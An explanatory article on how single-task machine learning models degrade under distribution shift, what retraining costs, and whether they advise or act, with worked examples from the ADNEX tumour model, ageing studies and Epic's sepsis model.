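# Single-task machine learning models in operational decisions: how they degrade, what retraining costs, and whether they advise or act

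## What a single-task model is, and how it goes out of date

A single-task model is a machine learning model trained to produce one kind of prediction or decision. Hospitals use them to flag patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), property companies to estimate what a house will sell for, and retailers to decide how much stock to order. Each model has its own training data, software pipeline and upkeep, so an organisation with thirty decisions to automate may have to maintain thirty models.

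Models need this upkeep because training fits them to data from a particular period, and they stay the same when patients, prices and customers later change. How much this matters depends partly on how far conditions have changed and partly on how the output is used. A bad estimate does little harm if a doctor reads and dismisses it, but it can lose a lot of money if it triggers a purchase.

### From training data to a decision

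ADNEX is a single-task model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using what doctors know about a patient before surgery. Its developers fitted it to data on 5,909 people who joined the research between 1999 and 2012. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example.

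Acting on that probability requires a decision threshold, the value at which the patient moves from one course of action to another. The commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%. The surgeon plans advanced surgery at or above it and conservative surgery below it. This figure reflects a medical judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable. Sepsis alerts also use a score and a locally chosen threshold. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives a threshold of 6 for inpatients at the university's own hospital and 5 or 6 at many others.

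Training fixes a model's inputs, the outcome it predicts and the numerical weights that connect them. The weights implicitly encode how common malignancy was among the training patients and how each input was associated with it. The threshold is separate from the model and anyone can change it, but a threshold of 10% only makes sense while about one in ten patients with an estimate of 10% has cancer.

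### Measuring the errors

A later study tried ADNEX on 894 women from the years 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold the model put 578 women in the high-risk group (414 malignant, 164 benign) and 316 in the low-risk group (296 benign, 20 malignant). Those four counts, together with the probabilities behind them, yield the measures that people use to judge such models:

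- Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91, and no threshold enters into it.
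- Calibration is the match between estimated probabilities and what actually happens. ADNEX's estimates added up to about 353 cancers, and the real number was 23% higher.

ADNEX ranked these women well but gave them probabilities that were too low. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery. A team that monitors only the AUROC of a running model will miss this kind of failure.

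### Three kinds of change

Engineers call a model brittle when its performance drops outside the conditions it was trained on. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of lane markings partly covered by snow, where the edges in the camera image no longer match the patterns from training. The usual fix is to collect more examples of the condition that caused the failure. Cummings doubts how far that can go, since each new sensor and each new kind of weather requires another expensive round of data collection.

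Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. In standard notation, x is the inputs and y is the outcome. P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) is how likely an outcome is given the inputs. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers were using different names for the same concepts, and proposed three types of shift.

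In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), does not. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its screening tests, so that measurements that were rare in the training data become routine. The measurements still relate to the disease in the same way, but the model saw too few such cases in training to learn that relationship well.

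In prior shift, the proportion of cases with each outcome, P(y), changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

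Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. If a heart unit starts to intervene earlier, for example, patients in the same physical state will deteriorate less often than the model predicts. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* raises the same possibility for a model moved between hospitals. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this type of shift the hardest of the three. One reason is that the inputs look normal, so nobody can see the change until new outcomes come in.

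Prior shift and concept shift are easy to confuse because P(y|x) changes in both. During an epidemic, for example, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than in summer. Under prior shift, this change follows arithmetically from the new P(y), so correcting the model for the new base rate fixes it, but that correction is not enough under concept shift.

Real changes can also fall into more than one category. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, in which a lender's old rule for interpreting income gradually fails as incomes rise. But if prices rise too, a given income no longer indicates the same ability to repay, which is concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combinations aside because they considered them rarer and too hard to solve.

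### The same model at a lower base rate

Prior shift, a change in the share of cases that are positive, P(y), can make a model's alerts unreliable without changing its sensitivity or specificity. Lipton and colleagues prove that these two rates stay the same. A fixed model's output depends on the outcome only through the inputs, so if positive and negative cases each look the same as before, the model flags the same share of each.

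Positive predictive value changes with the base rate, as it would for a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 run on 10,000 patients at two different base rates.

| Per 10,000 patients | 7% are positive | 2% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 700 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged (60%) | 420 | 120 |
| Other patients flagged (10%) | 930 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 1,100 |
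| Positive predictive value | 31% | 11% |

The model has not changed, but staff who used to find a real case in about one of every three alerts now find one in nine. The total number of alerts has hardly dropped, because healthy patients trigger most of them and there are now slightly more healthy patients.

A hospital can run the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate the new base rate from the alerts alone, before it has confirmed any new diagnoses. This is the useful part of the result of Lipton and colleagues. The share of patients flagged equals 0.60 times the base rate plus 0.10 times the share without the disease, so if 11% are flagged, the base rate must be (0.11 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 2%. The formula will still produce an estimate if the change is not a pure prior shift, but the estimate will be wrong.

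### Recalibrating, retraining and rebuilding

Recalibration adjusts a model's output scores or its alert threshold without changing the rest of the model. Retraining fits the model again on newer or local data, either from scratch or from its current state. Rebuilding changes the design, such as the inputs, the outcome it predicts or the type of model. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, describes similar levels of update and recommends choosing between them based on the kind and size of the deterioration and the amount of new data.

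When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities moved closer to the observed frequencies. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, as expected when estimates that were too low are raised and more women cross the 10% threshold. This kind of recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it could not improve their ranking. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a model gives the same output to patients with different true risks, no adjustment of that output can separate them. Separating them requires retraining or more information.

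It would be natural to conclude that retraining is the better repair whenever an organisation can afford it. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, give a good reason to hesitate. They fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American school students, using 14 questionnaire items to identify those who reported a suicide attempt in the past year, and applied it unchanged to four later surveys up to 2023. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. Average risk, meanwhile, came out too high in three of the four. (In three surveys, too, changes in the students' answers and changes in what those answers implied pulled the average risk in opposite directions, so mixed shifts may be less exotic than Moreno-Torres and colleagues supposed.)

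Ma and colleagues then gave each method of repair the same number of new records with known outcomes. With 250 records, shifting all the estimates up or down by one common amount beat refitting in all 50 paired trials. Refitting lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so 250 records contain about 25 positive cases, which is very few for estimating several dozen weights. The simple shift also needed a lot of data. It met the researchers' standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of trials with 1,000 records, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. The study used a small statistical model and survey data rather than clinical data, and refitting may well work better where new outcomes are plentiful, though often they are not.

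*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, found that recalibrating on recent data usually worked when the model was already miscalibrated, but sometimes made things worse. No model's calibration error grew steadily with time since training, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Ageing, the change in a model's error with time since its last training, should therefore be measured rather than assumed.

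### What retraining costs

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) lists the costs of retraining as computing and energy, the experts who deploy and maintain the model, data collection and cleaning, and the added risk of any new deployment. Validation should be included too.

Computing is the most visible part of retraining and, for many single-task models, probably the smallest. A score with 14 inputs refits in seconds. Labels, the known outcomes that training needs, can be slow or impossible to get. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. If it turned an applicant down on the old model's advice, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. These missing labels are a feedback effect, a change in the data that comes from people or systems acting on the model's predictions.

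A team needs to validate an updated model on labeled data that were not used to update it. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* shows that the update removes the errors that validation on the same data is meant to detect. Medical models may also need a regulator's approval.

Retraining can also make a model worse. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the ordinary practice of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data, then scored each accepted update on data held out from the start. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement or made the model worse. This happens because a team tries several candidates and keeps the one with the best score, which is partly due to luck. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of the accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most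 4% when the gain was above two points. Sunaryono used at most 2,430 labelled rows per trial, and a company with millions should see fewer false improvements. But routine retraining of a decent model tends to offer only small gains, which are the ones most likely to be false.

An update that improves a model's predictions overall can still disadvantage some people. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates on 78,475 emergency department visits in which only some patients had the newly added kind of data. The update that improved prediction also moved patients without that data down the alert lists. Clinicians who have learned when to trust the old model also have to learn when to trust the new one.

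The staleness cost is the loss from using an old model when a newly trained one would do better. The best interval between retrainings depends on how this cost compares with the cost of retraining.

### Advising and acting

In a recommendation-only system, the output takes effect only if a person approves it or carries it out. ADNEX is an example, since a surgeon decides on the operation. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person approving each case. An override is a person's decision to depart from a recommendation, and whether overrides help depends on what the person knows that isn't in the model's inputs.

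Several arrangements fall in between. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medication and logs it. In the first, the user confirms each entry before the system records it. In the second, the system records the entry immediately and the user can undo it. The third is fully automatic. By the definition above, the second version is already autonomous because the entry stands if the user does nothing, although it may feel like shared control.

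Large operations tend to find approval by exception attractive, because the system handles routine cases alone and passes only the rest to a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls this the "approver" level and places it fourth on a scale of five. A person is involved only when the system fails, in high-risk states, or where the user has required approval in advance. On the fifth level, people can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. The paper leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless, and how to detect consequential cases that nobody specified beforehand. Distribution shift makes those cases harder to detect, because after a concept shift the inputs look ordinary and the model's scores look as confident as before. The system may therefore fail to pass on the cases that most need a person.

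## An ageing test on 128 combinations of model and dataset

One way to measure ageing is to simulate deploying a model on many past dates and measure how well it performs afterwards. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) did this with four types of model and 32 datasets, and found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. The experiment is good evidence of what ageing can look like but much weaker evidence of how common it is, although people now often quote the 91% figure as a general fact about machine learning.

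### The simulated deployments

The four types of model were ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights), a random forest (the average of many decision trees), XGBoost (trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) and a neural network. All of them predicted a number. The datasets covered the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel (two datasets), examination delays at a hospital's outpatient sites (four), departure delays at American airports (15) and the next day's closing price of a company's shares (11).

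For each simulated deployment, the researchers picked a random date t0 and trained the model on the year of data that ended there. They measured its mean squared error (MSE, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) on test data from that time. Then they picked a random age dT, measured the error again on data from dT days later, and divided the second error by the first:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

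A result of 1 means the old model is as accurate as it was on its first day. A result of 2 means the MSE has doubled, which makes the typical error about 41% larger. The researchers ran 20,000 such deployments and plotted each result as a dot against the model's age. Lines for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles form an ageing curve.

Because the models started on random dates, a bad winter affects models of many different ages. If they had all started on the same day, a bad winter two years later would look like a failure that sets in at the age of two.

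Vela and colleagues included only combinations that worked well at first, with an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains) between 0.7 and 0.9. They also excluded datasets with gaps or abrupt changes in the outcome. Models are expected to fail after an abrupt change, and they wanted to know whether models also decline when there are no obvious warning signs in the data.

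### Slow decline, sudden failure and a widening spread

In some combinations the error grew gradually, no faster than linearly. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. A neural network trained on the weather data, for example, was accurate for about a year before it failed, so quarterly checks during that year would have found nothing wrong.

In a third pattern, the median error stays fairly low while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widens, so a typical deployment still does well but a growing number do badly. A team that tracks only average accuracy could easily miss this.

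Some curves also rose and fell on a yearly cycle. This happened with flight and patient delays, even though the models were usually predicting less than an hour ahead and the original data showed no visible seasons. When the researchers trained a weather network on three months of data instead of a full year, the cycle became stronger and its peaks higher. Such a model can recover without retraining when the season it was trained on returns, so its age in days is a poor measure of how outdated it is.

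### One dataset, two ageing curves

Ridge regression stayed accurate for several years on the same weather data where the neural network failed, with the same training and test periods. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone is not enough to explain model failures or to decide when to retrain.

The practical part of this seems right, because an alarm that monitors only the incoming data would give the same signal for both models and be wrong about one of them. A useful alarm also has to take the model's errors into account.

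Vela and colleagues go further, though, and call ageing a separate phenomenon whose true causes lie in the models and not in the data. This is hard to accept as stated, because the expected error of a fixed model depends only on the model and the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. If that distribution had stayed the same, the neural network would have had the same expected error after two years as on its first day. The weather data must have changed in a way that made the neural network less accurate but had little effect on the linear model. Distribution shift is therefore necessary for ageing but not sufficient, and the damage it does depends on the model.

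### What the 91% counts

Vela and colleagues give no threshold for degradation, which is the biggest problem with the 91% figure. They use a limit, a relative error of 2, only in a later analysis of two sample datasets. Their examples of "gradual degradation" include two curves that they describe as virtually unchanged for several years, so it is unclear whether the 91% includes such cases.

The same relative error can also matter more for some models than for others, depending on how accurate they were at the start. If the variance of the outcome stays the same, doubling the MSE lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, which many users could accept, but it lowers an R² of 0.7 to 0.4, which may make the model useless.

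Flights and shares account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and therefore for 104 of the 128 combinations. The same storms and holidays affect different airports, and share prices move with the same market, so many of these tests partly repeat each other. None of the models sorted cases into classes, as a sepsis alert or a fraud filter does. Excluding abrupt changes probably lowered the figure, since such changes do happen in real use.

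No organisation was using any of these models, so the experiment cannot show what share of deployed models degrade, or whether the loss would justify the cost of retraining. Later accounts tend to omit these limits. NannyML, a monitoring company, applied the result to models in general in the title of its blog post *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023). Pan (2026), in *The AI Feature Lifecycle Decay Problem*, attributed it to "32 production datasets".

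The master's thesis *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift* (Víquez Segura, 2023) repeated the test on weekly avocado sales in the United States and taxi demand in New York, and its results show how much depends on the counting rule. It included only models whose average error on test data was below 10%, and counted any later error above 15% as degradation. Only 11% to 16% of the avocado predictions crossed that line, depending on the type of model, but 91% to 100% of the avocado models counted as degraded because a handful of bad predictions was enough. For taxis, 23% to 49% of the predictions crossed the line and every model counted as degraded.

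The thesis also has problems. Víquez Segura reports at least 169 bad predictions for every linear taxi model in test windows of 180 days, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 49%. Choosing models by their score on a short test also lets in some that scored well by luck, and those will look worse later even if nothing has changed. Even so, "nearly all models degrade" and "most predictions stay within the limit" can both be true of the same experiment.

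### A stale model or harder data

A model's error can also grow because the task has become harder, in which case a new model would struggle too. Share prices are a simple example. If a price doubles, a forecast that is just as good in percentage terms has four times the MSE. The relative error that Vela and colleagues used mixes the two causes, but anyone who trains a new model at the later date t1 can separate them:

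MSE_old(t1) / MSE_old(t0) = [MSE_old(t1) / MSE_new(t1)] × [MSE_new(t1) / MSE_old(t0)]

The first factor on the right measures staleness by comparing the old and new models' errors on the same data. The second measures how much harder the task has become. Suppose the old model's MSE has risen from 100 to 180, and a new model gets 150 on the same cases. The relative error of 1.8 is then 1.2 times 1.5, and retraining would remove 30 of the 80 points of added error.

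Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose measures built on this kind of comparison. They divide the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the target year, and count how many years the ratio stays above a chosen limit. A model that classified land use in satellite images lasted 5.1 years on average, but it only had to keep 60% of the new model's accuracy. Few businesses would accept so low a limit, and a limit of 90% would have given a shorter life.

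In the largest test of this kind, *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023), Ji, Alaa and Sontag used insurance records of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes, such as new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and procedures, over the next three months. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then compared both on current data. They counted a task as affected if the newer model's AUROC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant.

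Only 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) met that standard. Of those, 62 fell in 2020, when the pandemic changed who visited a doctor and also disrupted sepsis alerts already in use. Of the 36 earlier cases, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of these came from changes in record-keeping. In one case, laboratories switched to a new formula for kidney function and recorded the results under a different code, so a model trained in 2017 could be marked wrong in 2018 even when it correctly predicted poor kidney function. After the researchers merged the codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on the 2018 data, so retraining was unnecessary.

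Ji and colleagues also tried the more familiar method of comparing a model with its own past score, as Vela and colleagues do. It flagged 72 tasks in which the old model's score had dropped, but a new model was clearly better in only 37 of them. It missed the other 61 of the 98 tasks in which a new model was better. One of these was predicting colonoscopies in 2020. The 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in its own year, so the method did not flag it, but a model trained on 2020 data scored higher still.

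Replacing 91% with 9.7% as a universal figure would be a mistake, because the old models in this study were only a year old and AUROC ignores calibration. Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients for whom the old model did worse, and found at least one such group in 93.0% of the tasks. They checked these groups on data held out from the search, so the result is not just an artefact of searching extensively. But a group could be defined partly by the outcome, such as patients aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, and a hospital cannot identify those patients in advance to give them a different model.

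### Testing on later data

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test rows, so both come from the same period. Whether this is a fair test depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID*, a 2026 benchmark paper, gives the example of two people with the same card payment records. An investigator looking for fraud among past payments can use a random split, but someone who wants to block new fraudulent payments needs a time-based split, in which every test case is later than the training data.

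Until recently, the standard benchmarks for tabular data (data in rows and columns, which models in business usually use) hardly tested this. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets from these benchmarks and found 53 that could contain drift over time, but only 15 with the timestamps needed to test for it. Their own benchmark, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, has eight datasets from industry, including insurance sales, loan defaults, Moscow house prices and food delivery times. When they switched from random to time-based splits of the same size, performance generally fell and the ranking of models changed, with XGBoost losing part of its lead over neural networks. A company that compares models on a random split may therefore choose the wrong one.

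Models aged differently on different datasets. Errors grew over time for insurance sales and house prices. For restaurant cooking times, performance dropped at particular times of day. For loan defaults, errors seemed to shrink as the model got older. Rubachev and colleagues explain that the outcomes may have become easier to predict, and that a model trained on the later period would have done better still.

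Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same benchmark to measure the effect of old training data. Teams often hold back the most recent data to choose between versions of a model, so the finished model is already somewhat out of date when it goes into use. Cai and Ye kept the validation and test data the same and moved the training period right up to the test period. Performance improved by an average of 1.62% across three models. The gain was largest, 2.19%, for a model that makes predictions by looking up similar past cases, as expected if old cases become less relevant. These gains are small, but the gap removed was only as long as the validation period, so the results don't rule out larger losses over several years.

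*Beyond IID* (2026), the broader successor to TabReD, selected 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates and set the time-based splits to suit each application. It compared eight conventional models with three tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables beforehand and can predict on a new one without separate training. The foundation models were competitive on time-based tasks with up to 100,000 training rows, while conventional models did better on large datasets. These results are useful for choosing a model but less useful for studying ageing, because each model is trained on all the data available up to the split and tested only as far ahead as the application requires.

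*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) covers a longer period, using American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. Holzinger and Colletti trained models to tell male from female students and tested them on portraits from later years. The most accurate networks started at about 93% accuracy and lost nearly 14 percentage points on average. The simplest network started at 69% and lost 7. Holzinger and Colletti argue that the features that best separate the classes in one period, such as details around the eyes, are also the first to stop being useful. They advise organisations to consider the time between retrainings as well as initial accuracy.

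Even after losing twice as many points, the best networks still scored about 79% on future years, against 62% for the simplest. The lead disappears only at the widest gaps between training and test years, so a team that retrains every few years would still want the more accurate model. Some of the loss may also come from changes in the data rather than stale models. Iovine and colleagues found that the two classes in the same portrait collection overlap more in later decades, which makes the task harder for any model.

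Performance was far more stable when the task was assigning scientific papers to subject areas. Most models lost only about 3 points of AUROC between 2000 and 2025, from a starting level of 97–98%. However, all of them relied on a language model that had learned its vocabulary from much later text than a team in 2005 could have used. The simulated early deployments therefore benefited from some later information, and a real model from that time would probably have aged faster.

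### When retraining changes little

Víquez Segura also tested whether regular retraining prevents the decline by updating each model twice as new data came in, with mixed results. On the avocado data, the linear model improved with retraining, but the random forest had its highest median error after the second update. Boosted trees did worst after the first update and returned to about their original level after the second. On the taxi data, retraining made little difference to the tree-based models, and the linear model got worse after its second update.

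The test's design may explain part of this. Each updated model faced a later test period than the one before it, so the comparison mixes the effect of retraining with changes in task difficulty. The avocado models also started from only 52 weekly rows with 33 input variables, which is very little data for a refit.

Forecasts from models trained on far more data stayed about as accurate when the models were retrained less often, which also reduced the computing needed. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) compared schedules from continuous retraining to none, using ten types of model that each learn from thousands of products at once. One dataset held daily sales for about 28,000 combinations of product and store at Walmart, and the other held weekly sales of about 15,000 products, mostly from online sellers. Zanotti recommends retraining periodically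 rather than never.

One plausible reason old models still forecast sales well is that they usually take recent sales as inputs, so when demand for a product rises, the forecast rises too, even though the weights stay the same. The model relies on a learned rule for predicting future sales from recent ones, and with thousands of products to learn from, that rule may change slowly. A model that relies on fixed facts about a customer or a house has to be retrained before its predictions can reflect a general rise or fall in what it predicts.

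## The Epic sepsis model: one national model, then retraining at each hospital

A model can fit its data badly from its first day of use if its developer trained it on patients from elsewhere. This is distribution shift between sites rather than over time. Hospitals have documented it unusually well for the sepsis model of Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Epic first gave hundreds of hospitals the same model, then replaced it with a design that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. The two versions allow only a rough comparison of a shared model with locally trained ones, because Epic changed several other things at the same time.

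The software gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes, based on vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. The score is not a probability (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). When it reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treating the patient for sepsis. The clinician decides, so the system only advises. Hospitals can also choose who gets the alerts. An Epic representative told Fierce Healthcare that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one suits the patients' own doctors and nurses.

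### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The newest of those data were more than two years old at release.

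Researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, about one for every eight hospitalisations flagged. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of those 843 cases, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

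Epic's spokesperson said in a statement published by TechTarget that the model would likely have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. That is a reasonable point, and whether finding 183 patients justifies 6,971 checks depends on how much time and money each check takes. Epic also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before going live and had picked a threshold that flags many patients. But the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen 6 from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

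### The dispute over the label

The better explanation for the gap is that the two sides were predicting different things. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so developers have to construct the label from other records. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that they disagreed about definition and timing. He was more critical of the model itself, describing it as "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing" in a remark repeated by Tech Brew (2021).

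Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that suspicion on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. When they counted every score up to discharge, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When they also removed scores from after clinicians first appeared to recognise the problem, for example by ordering antibiotics or a blood culture, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

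The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor had already ordered treatment. The last drop in performance may also be partly due to patients' records holding less information before treatment starts. Even so, a score that ranks patients no better than chance before treatment starts is of little use to a doctor deciding whether to treat.

A test at another site is consistent with this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that judged version 1 against diagnosis codes, which are close to the model's training label. The study found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of the range Epic advertised.

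### The same weights in different hospitals

The label cannot account for everything, because version 1 also varied a lot between hospitals within the same study. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the 11 results came from one study of a hospital network, and they ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. (The other two both came from Michigan over overlapping periods, so the pooled figure counts some of the same patients twice.)

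A different base rate alone would not change the AUROC, so the patients must have differed in some other way. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A plausible reason is that very ill patients have abnormal blood tests and vital signs even without sepsis, which makes it harder to tell who has it.

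The alert burden also differed between sites. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 1, at the same threshold of 6, flagged 4.9% of visits to two county emergency departments. At Michigan it had flagged 18% of hospitalisations. In the emergency departments, its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%.

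A national model can keep its accuracy at new hospitals. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, nearly the same as the 0.80 at Epic's own test sites. Death and transfers are easier to record than sepsis, which may have helped. But a clearly defined outcome doesn't guarantee that a model will perform as well as reported, because Epic's readmission model, like its sepsis model, fell short of the company's figures.

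### Spring 2020

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. In the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. In the three weeks after it, the daily average rose 43% to 1,363 alerts even though the number of patients fell 35% to 6,634, so 21% of patients triggered an alert.

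The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients from the total. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts divided by the remaining 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The drop in patients doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day.

The simplest explanation is that the new patients were very sick. More than a quarter of those hospitalised in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, and a working sepsis model ought to give such patients high scores. The model may also have become less accurate. A fast heart rate with a fever might have indicated bacterial sepsis in 2019 and a coronavirus infection in April 2020, which would be concept shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the alert counts alone can't separate the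 two explanations. The patients clearly changed, but evidence that the model broke is missing, even though people often cite the episode as an example of dataset shift breaking a model.

Either explanation gave Michigan good reason to pause the alerts. Many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward. Retraining would not have worked then, because there was less than a month of COVID-19 cases to learn from. Because the system only gave advice, the hospital could turn it off and clinicians could keep treating patients without it.

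### Version 2 and local training

Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, is a rebuilt model that hospitals can retrain. It uses gradient-boosted trees, the same family of methods as XGBoost. Tuttle and colleagues describe a model with 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates. Epic also replaced the billing-code label with Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection.

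The new label still depends partly on doctors' decisions, because researchers normally infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. So a patient whose sepsis nobody treats does not count as a case.

Dutta and colleagues describe the local training at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospitals' team matched each input to the corresponding entry in its records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023. The team then ran the model from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians, and found no decline in accuracy over those months. This is mildly reassuring about degradation over time, although the test ended only 15 months after the last training data.

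The largest test of version 2 is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026). It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model on their own historical data. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition to identify cases and found the score threshold that would catch 60% of them at each system.

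| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before onset, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

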